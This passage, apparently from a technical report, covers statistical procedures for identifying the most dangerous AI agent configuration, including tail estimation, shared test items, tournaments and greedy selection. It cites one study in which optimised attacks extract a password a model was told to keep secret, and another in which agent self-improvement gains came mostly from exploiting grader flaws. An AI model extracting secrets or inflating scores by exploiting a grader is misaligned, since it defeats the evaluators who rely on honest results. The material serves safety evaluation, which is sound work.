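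Many AI severity scores have a maximum, so they cannot have a regularly varying tail. The ratio estimator still produces a tail index for them. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and γ is 75, the index is about 0.15, which implies a probability of about 0.04% for an impossible score above 200. Ahn and Kim state that their method does not work for light tails. For a rubric, CVaR at a level that the data can support is a better choice. The tail index suits open-ended quantities such as money lost or records exposed, although these also have an upper limit.

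An unbounded score doesn't guarantee the right tail shape either. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the Jones forecast's error into parts. One is sampling noise, which usually pushes the forecast up when the line is fitted to ten points. Another is curvature in the tail, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than the straight line implies and too low if it is heavier. For Pareto and bounded scores, the forecast also has an error that does not shrink relative to the noise as the test set grows.

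They then tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underpredicted the highest risk for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Jones and colleagues had found mostly overestimates, so an evaluator cannot correct the forecast by adding a standard margin. The curvature also depends on the model, so the forecasts can be wrong by different factors and rank the candidates incorrectly.

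One partial check is to repeat the selection with several values of γ, or with the top 10, 20 and 50 scores. If the pick changes, the data don't clearly identify one worst candidate. Even if the pick stays the same, it could be wrong, because the tail could change shape beyond the largest observation.

Any such check can fail when losses have a mixture of causes. Suppose a configuration usually makes small accounting errors, but in one run in 2,000 it misreads an instruction and empties an account. There is a 90% chance that 200 runs include no emptied account, in which case their tail may look light at every γ. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can predict the rare results.

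They built such a case by instructing a model to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model until the forecast became accurate, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. This helps a developer who can retrain the model and has large sets of training prompts, but not an evaluator who has to compare configurations as they are.

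The evaluator can instead list the plausible causes of severe failure and test each one separately, for example with prompts that contain ambiguous instructions. Each pair of configuration and cause then becomes a candidate, which multiplies the number of candidates. This approach can still miss a cause nobody thought of. It also doesn't show how often each cause will arise in use, which depends on how deployment inputs differ from test inputs. But 50 runs aimed at ambiguous instructions will probably reveal more about the emptied account than another 1,000 ordinary runs, which would have a 61% chance of missing it.

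## Testing candidates on the same items

Evaluators usually run every configuration on the same test items, so the results are not independent, although most of the calculations so far have assumed they are. If the items happen to be easy, every configuration completes more of them and the ranking changes little. Simulation researchers produce this effect deliberately by giving every candidate the same random inputs, a technique called common random numbers. It can halve the number of runs a comparison needs, but it conflicts with rules that give some candidates more runs than others.

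### The variance of a difference

Let ρ be the correlation between A's and B's results across items, which measures how strongly the two tend to complete the same ones. The difference between their results on one item has variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If A and B are tested on separate items, ρ is zero and the variance is 0.21 + 0.1824 ≈ 0.392. If they share items and ρ is 0.5, the last term subtracts 0.196 and leaves about 0.197. The number of runs needed for a given error level is proportional to this variance, so reducing the chance of ranking B above A to 1% takes about 295 runs of each with shared items, instead of 590 with separate ones. With 200 runs of each, sharing items lowers that chance from 9% to about 3%.

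For yes-or-no outcomes, only the items on which the two configurations disagree affect their order. With ρ at 0.5, only A succeeds on 13% of the items and only B succeeds on 7%. If their results were independent, these figures would be 23% and 17%. A leads by six points either way, but the correlation halves the share of items on which they disagree, from 40% to 20%, which makes the lead easier to detect.

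Two yes-or-no outcomes with different probabilities can't be perfectly correlated. The maximum correlation is 0.86 between A and B, reached if A completes every item that B completes, and 0.35 between A and E. Shared items therefore help most when comparing candidates with similar probabilities, which are the hardest to separate.

Testing two candidates on the same items increases the number of runs needed when their results are negatively correlated. Suppose A has a browser and B has a code interpreter, and each completes only the tasks that suit its tool. If they never complete the same item, ρ is −0.37 and the variance rises to 0.536. Reaching the 1% error level takes about 806 runs of each, more than with separate items. The evaluator could draw separate items for the two, but fixing the share of each task type in the test set is probably better, because it removes the noise from drawing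 too many browser tasks by chance.

### The noise that remains

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, use a simple model of where the correlation comes from. The score of candidate i on item j is

X = qᵢ + dⱼ + ε

where qᵢ is the candidate's true level, dⱼ is the effect of the item's difficulty and ε is everything else. Both candidates face the same dⱼ, so it cancels in their difference, while the two ε terms remain. The correlation equals difficulty's share of the total variance, so a ρ of 0.5 means that difficulty accounts for half of the noise.

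The randomness in a model's own output is part of ε. Simulation engineers can often synchronise such randomness by reusing the random number generator's seed, but this probably does little for language models, because two configurations soon produce different text and the same random numbers then apply to different choices. A grader's random mistakes also don't cancel when one configuration's score is subtracted from the other's. Leniency on a particular item does cancel, because it raises both scores, but a preference for one configuration's style of answer remains in the difference.

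Testing candidates on the same items also doesn't remove variation between training runs. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar kind of variation for methods that improve an agent without retraining its model. A language model rewrites the agent's prompt, skills, memory or code, and most of the methods keep the versions that score higher. They tested seven methods on up to six models and four benchmarks. They repeated each method from scratch at least eight times and evaluated every resulting agent 8 or 16 times on the same test items, for a total of 1,030 repetitions and more than 2.1 million task attempts.

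This design separates the evaluation noise σ², which is the variance between repeated evaluations of the same agent, from the run-to-run variance τ², which is the variance between the true scores of agents from separate repetitions. With M evaluations of each agent, Zeng and colleagues estimate τ² as the variance of the agents' average scores minus σ²/M, the evaluation noise left in those averages. The test items never changed, so σ² contains no noise from the choice of items, and sharing items cannot reduce it further.

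On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, σ reached 4.5 percentage points. It ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points on the other three benchmarks, while τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points across all four. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the new method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 repetitions per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench, according to the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues used, with σ² + τ² in place of σ². One repetition is too few even to pick the best method, since on Terminal-Bench the best of four then ranked first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

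An evaluator who compares finished checkpoints can ignore τ², because the checkpoints are the candidates. τ² matters if the evaluator wants to know which training recipe produces the riskiest models. Suppose τ is 3 points and σ is 4. Training one model and evaluating it 16 times leaves a variance of 9 + 16/16 = 10, and further evaluations of that model can't bring the variance below 9. Training four models and evaluating each once leaves a variance of (9 + 16)/4 = 6.25.

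Zeng and colleagues also tested selection with 100 candidate skill documents (written instructions for the agent) and 11 tasks. When they chose between two documents by the result of one attempt, they picked the better one 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. This doesn't show that selection would fail with a few hundred attempts, but many improvement methods select on this little data, and their errors accumulate. In 16 repetitions of two such methods, the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they retested the same versions with eight attempts per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

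The large gains examined mostly came from flaws in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. Adding one sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. Repairing the flawed evaluations reduced the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8. Testing candidates on the same items does not correct for a flaw that only one candidate exploits.

### Procedures that use the correlation

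Rinott's guarantee assumes independent results, so an evaluator who uses shared items can't just put the smaller variance into the formula. Nelson and Matejcik (1995), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation*, presented two procedures that use the correlation. One relies on the Bonferroni inequality, which holds however the comparisons depend on one another, so its guarantee is safe but conservative. The other achieves exactly the promised PCS if the variance of the difference is the same for every pair of candidates, and may fall slightly short otherwise. With a correlation of 0.5, that variance is 0.20 for A and B and 0.17 for A and D, but only 0.08 for D and E, so the condition roughly holds among the riskier configurations and fails among the safer ones.

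The Kim–Nelson procedure needs no change, because it already estimates the variance of the differences between matched runs. If A's correlation is 0.5 with B, C and D and 0.35 with E, the approximation used earlier gives an average total of about 490 runs, compared with 930 for independent results. The maximum for A and B falls from 868 runs each to 435, so the procedure is much more likely to finish within 1,000 runs.

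OCBA is harder to adapt because it deliberately gives candidates unequal numbers of runs. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, for given numbers of runs, the difference between two averages has the smallest variance when the candidate with fewer runs has seen only items that the other has also seen. Suppose B has n_B runs and A has those same items plus some more, for a total of n_A. The variance of the difference between their averages is then

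(σ_A² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

If ρ is above about 0.54, the first term is negative, so extra runs of A make the comparison less precise. With a ρ of 0.6 and 100 runs of B, raising A's runs from 100 to 200 increases the variance by about 8%, because A's average then includes many items that B was not tested on and less of the difficulty cancels. For a fixed total number of runs, A and B should get equal numbers whenever ρ is above 0.07.

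Fu, Hu and colleagues derived the exact best allocation for two candidates and proposed an approximation for more than two in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Correlated Sampling* (2004). They returned to the problem in *Simulation Allocation for Determining the Best Design* (2007). An evaluator who keeps the ordinary OCBA formula should at least check whether any of the leader's extra runs are matched by runs of its closest rival on the same items.

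Elimination algorithms largely avoid the conflict, because every candidate still in the comparison has run on the same items. In the running example, Sequential Halving gives A and B 343 runs each. It picks the wrong configuration 4–5% of the time with separate items, but less than 1% of the time with shared items and a correlation of 0.5. That is a larger improvement than any of the allocation rules achieved over equal allocation, and it requires only giving every configuration the items in the same order.

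### Correcting averages from different items

Some evaluators will still want to run more items on some configurations than on others, for example because they cannot schedule elimination rounds. Raw averages can then mislead. If agents complete the first 100 items in a list of 400 ten percentage points more often than the average item, a configuration that stops after those 100 will look ten points riskier than an equally risky one that runs all 400. Randomizing the order removes this systematic bias, but the first 100 items may still be easier by chance.

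Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, correct for the missing items within a Bayesian procedure. It treats the candidates' results on each item as a draw from a joint normal distribution with unknown averages and correlations. All candidates run the same first batch and then work through a common list, so each one's missing items are always at the end. With two candidates, of which B has fewer runs, the corrected average for B is

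X̄_B + β × (A's average on all its items − A's average on the items B has seen)

where β = ρσ_B/σ_A, estimated from the data. Suppose A completes 35% of the first 200 items but 30% of all 400, while B has run only the first 200 and completed 27%. The first half was apparently easier. With ρ at 0.5, β is about 0.47, and B's corrected average is 24.7%.

Görder and Kolonko tested the procedure on 20 candidates with normally distributed results and correlations from −0.9 to 0.9. Using the correlations took fewer runs than ignoring them, especially when they were positive. The procedure also needed far fewer runs than KN++, even though KN++ had a δ ten times as large. Their guarantees differ, however, because the Bayesian procedure stops when its posterior probability of correct selection, which it has to approximate, is high enough. Its first batch should also contain at least as many items as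 there are candidates, which is easy with five configurations but takes many runs when there are hundreds.

Zouhar and colleagues use their additive model for the same purpose. They estimate every candidate's level and every item's difficulty by least squares, predict the missing scores, and average each candidate's observed and predicted scores over the same full set of items. They first test every candidate on five items, then repeatedly choose the next candidate to test at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank. The top-ranked candidate is therefore twice as likely to be chosen as the second and three times as likely as the third.

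The justification for this rule is that errors near the top matter most. If candidate i has weight wᵢ and all candidates are equally noisy, dividing the runs in proportion to √wᵢ minimises the weighted sum of the averages' variances. Weights of 1/rank² then give the 1/rank rule. This doesn't generally maximise the PCS, because the rule ignores how far apart the candidates are. In the running example, it would eventually give B about 219 of the 1,000 runs and A about 438, although B needs nearly as many as A.

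Zouhar and colleagues tested these ideas on stored human ratings from 37 machine-translation campaigns, which averaged 15 models and 570 items each. They measured how well the ranking from part of the data agreed with the ranking from all of it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and mistakes near the top of the ranking count most. The table gives averages across budgets.

| Allocation | Random order, raw averages | Easy items first, raw averages | Easy items first, additive model | Hard and cheap items first, additive model |
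|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.942 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.949 | 0.749 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| Rank-weighted | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.903 | 0.962 |

When easy items came first and candidates were scored by raw averages, both adaptive rules did worse than equal allocation. With the additive model, both did better than equal allocation. Successive Rejects did badly with raw averages partly because the measure compares candidates that dropped out early with those that stayed to the end. An evaluator who only wants the top candidate doesn't need that comparison.

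The model also let the evaluators choose items deliberately, and starting with hard items that were cheap to rate gave the best results. However, difficulty may not be additive for rare harmful behavior. An item that raises A's probability of completion from 0.30 to 0.60 can hardly add 30 percentage points to E's, so a model of the odds is likely to fit better than a model of the probabilities.

### Learning from earlier models' results

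*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) uses such a model. Its method, PULSE, describes each candidate and each item by a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability of success. The model can represent, for example, a configuration that is strong on coding items and weak on legal ones. PULSE estimates the items' numbers from earlier models' results on the same benchmark and updates the candidates' numbers as new results arrive.

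Predictions can be wrong, so PULSE corrects them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a configuration has completed 12 of the 40 it has run. The model predicts a 25% chance of completion on each of the other 60, or 15 more completions, which would make the score 27%. In fact the configuration would complete only 12 of those 60, so its true score is 24%. PULSE runs one of the 60 at random and multiplies the prediction's error on that item by 60. A completion adds 60 × 0.75 = 45 to the total and gives an estimate of 72%, while a failure subtracts 15 and gives 12%. Completion happens one time in five, so the estimate averages

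0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 12% = 24%

which is correct even though the predictions were too high. Individual estimates are very noisy, so PULSE averages them over many steps and runs items in batches (64 in the experiments). Better predictions leave smaller errors to multiply and therefore less noise. If past predictions have been poor, PULSE gives them less weight. It chooses the next candidate in the same way as UCB-E.

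Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on stored results for about 4,400 models. The older half provided the training data, and the newer 2,200 or so were the candidates. They also varied the difficulty by using subsets of 1,000 models in which the top two were about one, two or three points apart. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the top model 95% of the time. The budget of 540,800 calls was about 2% of the calls needed to run all 2,200 models on the larger benchmark's 12,000 questions. A version without the correction, which treated the predictions as real results, did worse than UCB-E throughout.

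The experiments are better evidence for PULSE than its formal guarantee. Tolochinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound on the PCS, but the bound is below zero at the setting used in the experiments. The savings also depend on results from many earlier models on the same items. A safety team with five configurations and a newly written test has no such results, and would do better simply to run all five on the same items. PULSE is more likely to help a developer who runs the same test suite on every new checkpoint.

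### Top on these items or top in general

PULSE defines a candidate's true value as its average over a fixed benchmark. If the candidate's result on each item never varies, running every item once gives that value exactly. But a safety evaluator usually cares about a wider range of tasks, of which the benchmark is only a sample.

Suppose A and B each give the same result whenever they repeat an item, and their results have a correlation of 0.5 across items. If an evaluator draws 50 items at random from a large population of tasks, B will complete more of them than A about 17% of the time (counting half of the ties), even though A is riskier in the population. Running those 50 items again cannot correct the mistake. With 500 items, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

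An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the benchmark should therefore keep the ordinary standard error of the difference, even after running every item, and use any remaining budget on new items before repeating old ones. That standard error assumes the items are a random sample of the tasks that matter, which is rarely true of a published benchmark.

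## Selecting among thousands of candidates

Shared test items reduce the noise in each comparison, but the number of comparisons can still become unmanageable. Eight checkpoints, eight sets of tools, eight system prompts and eight sampling settings make 4,096 configurations. Hong and colleagues give a scheduling example in which three components with 50 choices each make 125,000 candidates.

A budget of 1,000 runs is too small to test each of 4,096 configurations even once. Bjarnason and colleagues measured roughly 426,000 tokens per attempt for coding agents. At that rate, 100 runs of each configuration would use about 174 billion tokens. Selection on this scale is therefore realistic mainly for tests that use few tokens, such as single prompts with short answers.

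### Why the budget outgrows the number of candidates

The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a weaker one will have the highest average by chance. Suppose the top candidate has a true value of 0.1, all the others have 0, and the outcomes are normal with variance 0.25. After 100 runs each, the standard error of every average is 0.05, so the top candidate's true lead is two standard errors. The PCS is about 82% with four candidates but only about 6% with 4,096, because the highest average among the other 4,095 is typically about 3.6 standard errors above its true value.

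The largest of k independent normal errors is roughly √(2 ln k) standard errors. Keeping it below a gap of γ takes about

n = 2σ² ln k / γ²

runs of each candidate, so the total grows as k log k. In the example, n rises from 69 for four candidates to 416 for 4,096.

The Kim–Nelson procedure has the same problem because it divides its error allowance among k − 1 comparisons. In the running example, with δ at 0.06, A and B could take up to 868 runs each. If they were two of 4,096 configurations, the limit would be about 2,900 runs each. Hong and colleagues explain that the procedures of Bechhofer, Rinott and Paulson also need more than order k runs, because they all compare the top candidate with every rival.

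OCBA does no better. Hong, Jiang and Zhong (2022), in *Solving Large-Scale Fixed-Budget Ranking and Selection Problems*, showed that a broad class of fixed-budget procedures needs a budget of order k log k to keep the PCS from falling to zero as k grows. According to Fan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Review of Large-Scale Simulation Optimization*, even the allocation that maximises the PCS when the true values are known needs this much. Better estimates therefore wouldn't help. An allocation fixed in advance has to guard against a high score by chance from every rival, although only a few will get one.

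Every candidate needs at least one run, so the total number of runs must grow at least in proportion to k, the number of candidates. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (Li, Fan and Hong, 2023) calls a fixed-budget procedure sample optimal if, for some constant c, a budget of ck runs keeps the probability of correct selection (PCS) above a fixed positive level however large k becomes. A fixed-confidence procedure is sample optimal if its average number of runs grows only in proportion to k while it keeps its promised PCS. The fixed-budget definition is lenient, since a procedure whose PCS settled at 1% would satisfy it.

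### Halving the field

Median elimination, which Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues published in 2006, was an early procedure whose total number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, k. In each round it runs all remaining candidates equally often and drops the lower-scoring half. The top candidate is dropped only if about half the field scores above it, so a few lucky rivals can't eliminate it. The number of runs per candidate rises each round, but more slowly than the number of candidates falls, which keeps the total proportional to k. Sequential Halving works in a similar way on a fixed budget.

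Zhong and Hong (2022), in *Knockout-Tournament Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*, run the selection as a knockout tournament. Their procedure pairs the candidates, uses the Kim–Nelson procedure to decide each match, and sends the winners to the next round. With 4,096 candidates, the top one has to win 12 matches instead of beating all 4,095 others.

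The error allowance for a match in round r is α/2^r, so the allowances for the top candidate's matches add up to less than α. At 95% PCS, a first-round match may go wrong 2.5% of the time, and the final only 0.0012% of the time. The Kim–Nelson procedure would require almost exactly the final's error level in all 4,095 of its comparisons with the top candidate, whereas the knockout procedure requires it only in the final. Match length grows roughly linearly with r, but each round has half as many matches as the one before, so the total length of all matches is again proportional to k.

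Both candidates in a match can run on the same items, which keeps the benefit of correlated results. When candidates are nearly tied, the top one might lose to a slightly weaker one, which might then lose to one slightly weaker still, and the differences could add up over 12 rounds. According to Hong and colleagues, the procedure can guarantee good selection if the evaluator divides δ among the rounds.

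Hong, Jiang and Zhong adapted the tournament to a fixed budget and proved that the total number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to k. One such schedule gives each remaining candidate rc/4 runs in round r, for a total of at most ck. In the example with values of 0.1 and 0, setting c = 100 gives each candidate 25 runs in the first round, 50 in the second and 75 in the third. The top candidate wins its first three matches with probabilities of 76%, 84% and 89%. These probabilities approach 100% fast enough to keep their product from falling to zero. The PCS is about 43% with 4,096 candidates and settles at about 42% as k grows.

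A tournament can also work without scores. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017), each comparison shows only which of two candidates came out ahead. This would suit a grader who can tell which of two responses is more harmful but can't rate either reliably. A match takes ln(2/α)/(2ε²) comparisons, where ε is the smallest departure from a 50% win rate that matters. With ε at 0.1 and α at 5%, that is about 184 comparisons.

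### Always running the leader

Li and colleagues found that a much cruder rule is also sample optimal. Their greedy procedure runs every candidate once, then gives each further run to whichever candidate currently has the highest average. When the budget runs out, it picks the candidate with the highest average.

They tested the rule on the example above, with true values of 0.1 and 0, a variance of 0.25 and a budget of 100 runs per candidate. As k rose from 4 to 4,096, OCBA's PCS fell towards zero, while the greedy procedure's settled at around 25%. The greedy procedure's result is surprising because it never deliberately explores.

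The proof is easiest to follow if the top candidate has no noise, so that its average always equals its true value μ₁. A rival gets more runs only while its own average is above μ₁. Once the average falls below μ₁, the rival is never the leader again and its average stays where it is. Let Nᵢ be the number of runs that rival i needs to fall below this boundary. The procedure picks the top candidate exactly when

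N₂ + N₃ + … + N_k + 1 ≤ B

where B is the budget. The Nᵢ are independent, and by the law of large numbers their sum is close to k times their average. In the experiment that average is about 4. Some lucky rivals take hundreds of runs to cross the boundary, but most cross it on the first or second, so a budget of slightly more than 4k is enough when k is large.

The top candidate's average also changes as runs are added, so Li and colleagues use the lowest value it ever reaches as the boundary. If this boundary is above the rivals' true value, each rival still needs only a finite number of runs on average to fall below it. If it is below that value, the budget runs out before thousands of rivals have fallen below the boundary, and the procedure picks one of those rivals.

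Both parts of the argument use the same function:

C(x) = exp( Σₙ Φ(−x√n)/n )

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A rival needs C(x) runs on average to fall below a boundary x standard deviations above its true value. The top candidate's average has a probability of 1/C(x) of never falling more than x standard deviations below its own. In the experiment, the gap is 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 runs per candidate, the rivals can reach a boundary only 0.007 above their true value, which leaves the top candidate a margin of 0.193. The probability that it stays within that margin is about 24%, which agrees with the simulation.

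Li and colleagues proved that this limit is exact when all the rivals are tied and all variances are equal. Their proof avoids the looseness of the Bonferroni inequality because it doesn't add up the error probabilities of k − 1 comparisons.

### Exploring first

A larger budget hardly helps the greedy procedure. Even with unlimited runs per candidate, the top candidate's margin in the experiment can't exceed the full gap of 0.2, so the PCS for large k is at most about 25%. Li and colleagues call the procedure inconsistent for this reason.

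The problem is easy to see when each run either produces the failure or doesn't. If A, whose true probability is 0.30, doesn't produce the failure on its first run, its average is zero. Among thousands of configurations, at least one other will almost certainly produce the failure on its first run, and its average will then stay above zero, so A never gets a second run. The PCS therefore can't exceed about 30%, or about 0.1% for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

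The fix is to run every candidate n₀ times before the greedy phase begins. Li and colleagues proved that this explore-first procedure remains sample optimal and can reach any PCS below 100% if c is large enough. The greedy phase needs little of the budget because the number of runs it requires per candidate shrinks exponentially as n₀ grows. In their tests with 8,192 candidates, PCS was close to its best when exploration used about 50% to 80% of the budget and all rivals were tied, and over a wider range when they weren't. PCS collapsed when exploration used the whole budget.

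The table compares these methods on the example with values of 0.1 and 0. The greedy figure comes from the experiment, and the others are calculations under the normal model.

| Method, at 100 runs per candidate | PCS with 4,096 candidates |
|---|---|
| Equal allocation | about 6% |
| Greedy | about 25% |
| Fixed-budget knockout | about 43% |
| Explore first (80 runs each), then greedy | about 75% |

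The procedures rank differently on other problems. Li and colleagues also tested a standard production problem with 41,624 candidates, again at 100 runs per candidate. The explore-first procedure had a PCS of only 30%, compared with 40% for knockout. An improved explore-first procedure reached 63% by using a fifth of the budget to rank the candidates roughly and then exploring the higher-ranked ones more. Sequential Halving did best, with a PCS of 69% and a PGS of 96%, although nobody had proved its original form sample optimal. An evaluator who already uses Sequential Halving for a handful of configurations therefore has little reason to switch procedures when there are thousands.

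### Running many tests at once

Evaluators would run thousands of configurations in parallel, but this can bias the early results because shorter runs finish first. Suppose 200 runs of configuration A start together, a refusal takes one minute, and completing the harmful task takes ten. After five minutes, the evaluator has about 140 refusals and no completions, so A looks harmless. If failed attempts instead ran until they hit a step limit, the early results would make A look far more dangerous than it is.

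In *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*, Ni, Henderson and colleagues (2015) avoid this by fixing the number of runs in a batch and waiting for all of them to finish. The procedure then uses the batches in the order they started. Discarding agent runs that time out would bring the bias back, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how to score them.

If a procedure waits for every run to finish, one stalled run can hold up the comparison. Jun Luo and colleagues published an alternative in 2015 that uses results in the order they arrive. According to Hong and colleagues, it replaces the exact PCS guarantee with one that holds only in the limit.

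The good selection procedure of Ni and colleagues combines screening with Rinott's two-stage method:

1. Time a few runs of each candidate to balance the load, then discard their results, since run time may be related to outcome. (This step is optional.)
2. Run every candidate a set number of times, estimate the variances and drop clearly inferior candidates.
3. Run the survivors in batches and continue dropping candidates, up to a set number of batches. Noisy candidates and those with short runs get larger batches.
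4. If more than one candidate remains, use Rinott's procedure to choose among them.

For normal outcomes, this guarantees a PGS of, for example, 95%, with the 5% allowance for error split into 2.5% for losing the top candidate during screening and 2.5% for the final choice. However, the procedure cannot use shared items, and Hong and colleagues think it uses more runs than necessary.

Comparing every pair of 4,096 candidates takes about 8.4 million comparisons per round. If one central machine did them all, the others would sit idle, so Ni and colleagues divide the candidates among the machines. Each machine compares the candidates in its own group with one another and with the best candidates so far from other groups. To reduce the number of messages, machines report only after a batch of runs, such as 100. In one test, the procedure chose among more than a million candidates in under six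 minutes on about 1,000 processor cores.

Those simulations were very short. When a single agent run takes minutes, even millions of comparisons take a negligible share of the time, and idle machines and completion-time bias matter more. Knockout tournaments suit this situation because each machine can hold its own tournament and report only the winner. The greedy phase is harder to split across machines. Li and colleagues ran the leader in batches of up to 200 with almost no loss of PCS, but the time saved per machine shrank as they added machines.

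Some procedures avoid pairwise comparisons. Parallel adaptive survivor selection, by Linda Pei, Barry Nelson and Susan Hunter, compares each candidate with a moving standard, which in one version is a weighted average of the survivors' results. Fan and colleagues explain in their 2024 review that it is designed to keep all the good candidates instead of picking one, and that it limits the expected share of good candidates it wrongly drops. This may be more useful to a safety team that wants a list of dangerous configurations to fix.

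### Grouping candidates that rise and fall together

Most parallel procedures assign candidates to machines at random. The procedure in *Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (Zhang and Peng, 2024) first estimates which candidates have highly correlated results and assigns those candidates to the same machine. Each machine selects a local winner, and the process repeats with the winners until few enough remain for one final comparison.

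When correlated candidates are grouped together, much of the noise cancels in comparisons within each group, as it does with shared test items. For two candidates with equal variances, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of 3.5. The method requires only a rough grouping of the candidates, not precise correlations. Zhang and Peng proved that it is sample optimal if the clusters stay below a fixed size and the top candidate keeps a constant lead.

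Configurations built on the same checkpoint would probably form clusters, so the evaluator could group them by checkpoint without estimating anything. However, a shared set of tools might have more influence than a shared checkpoint on which items the configurations complete.

### What AI configurations may break

The proofs of sample optimality for correct selection assume that the top candidate's lead stays above a constant as k grows. This assumption is doubtful when new candidates are small variations on old ones. If an evaluator adds a hundred rewordings of the riskiest system prompt, some will probably be almost exactly as risky as the original. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the explore-first procedure's PCS could fall to zero when the lead shrank as k grew.

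Good selection is the more sensible goal here, but its proof for the greedy procedures requires the number of good candidates to stay bounded. More good candidates should make the task easier, and in the experiments the probability of good selection did approach 100% when their number grew in proportion to √k, but not when they made up a fixed share of all candidates. Li and colleagues suggest that the good candidates may then use up so many runs that inferior candidates with lucky results never get enough runs to fall behind.

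An evaluator in that position could more simply test a random sample of the configurations. Suppose one of the eight sets of tools largely determines the risk, so that 512 of the 4,096 configurations are about equally dangerous. A random sample of 50 would miss all 512 only about 0.1% of the time. The evaluator could then select among those 50, giving each about 80 times as many runs as it would get if the same budget were split across all 4,096.

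All these procedures also treat the candidates' true values as unrelated, which wastes information when configurations share parts. With 10 runs of each configuration, every set of tools appears in 5,120 runs, so its average completion rate can be estimated with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. If the effects of checkpoint, tools, prompt and sampling settings added up, 29 numbers would be enough to give the completion rates of all 4,096 configurations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that methods that use such structure may be much more efficient than theirs.

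The most dangerous configuration may be risky because of a particular combination, such as a payment tool with a prompt that tells the agent not to ask for confirmation. A model that only adds up separate effects would underestimate that risk. It seems safer to use the model to choose most of the finalists, add some configurations at random, and then run each finalist directly to make the final selection.

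## Choosing on risk and capability together

The most dangerous configuration may be one that nobody would deploy because it does its ordinary work badly. An evaluator may therefore want to measure usefulness as well as harm. Each run then gives two scores, and there may be no candidate that ranks first on both.

### Dominance and the Pareto set

Suppose each run in the running example includes an ordinary task as well as the harmful one. A configuration's usefulness is its true probability of completing the ordinary task. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as useful and no more harmful, and strictly better on at least one measure. The Pareto set consists of the configurations that no other configuration dominates.

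| Configuration | Harm | Usefulness | Which configuration dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.55 | B |
| B | 0.24 | 0.72 | none |
| C | 0.20 | 0.46 | D |
| D | 0.12 | 0.50 | none |
| E | 0.05 | 0.40 | none |

The Pareto set is B, D and E. Choosing among them means deciding how much extra harm to accept for a gain in usefulness, but a developer who wants more usefulness and less harm has no reason to choose A or C. An evaluator looking for danger can reverse the harm score, so that more harm counts as better. The Pareto set is then A and B, because no other configuration is at least as harmful and at least as useful as either of them.

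An estimated set can leave out a true member (an exclusion error) or let in a dominated candidate (an inclusion error). With 200 runs of each configuration and independent scores, C gets into the estimated set about 18% of the time, mostly because its usefulness is only 0.04 below D's. Configuration A gets in about 7% of the time, and D drops out about 2.5% of the time. The whole set is right about 73% of the time, whereas the same number of runs identifies the riskiest configuration 91% of the time.

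If a person will review the set before deciding, an inclusion error takes up some of the reviewer's time. An exclusion error is probably worse, because the reviewer never sees the missing candidate.

### Extending OCBA to two scores

Lee, Chew and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, introduced a version of OCBA called MOCBA. It gives each candidate an index, which is the sum of the probabilities that each other candidate dominates it. If the scores are independent, the probability that j dominates i is the product of the probabilities that j is better on each score. With 200 runs each and estimates equal to the true values, D's index is about 0.025 and C's is about 1.07. (The index can exceed 1 because it is a sum.)

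After a first batch, the procedure puts the candidates with the lowest indices into the estimated set. It then works out how much a few more runs of each candidate would lower the indices of the set's members, and runs the candidate whose extra runs would lower them most. This version assumes the evaluator knows the set's size, which is rarely realistic. In an example with five candidates and three scores, the best allocation of 400 runs did as well as 550 runs divided equally.

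Lee, Chew and colleagues (2010), in *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models*, added measures of the two errors. Yoon and Bekker (2017) explain in *Single- and Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection Procedures in Simulation* that the method minimises upper bounds on the error probabilities, much as ordinary OCBA optimises a bound on PCS. They call MOCBA the most popular method for this problem but also "extremely complicated and very difficult to apply". A simpler alternative by Jürgen Branke and Wen Zhang gives the next few runs to the candidate whose new results are most likely to change the estimated set.

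### Why the exact optimum is hard to compute

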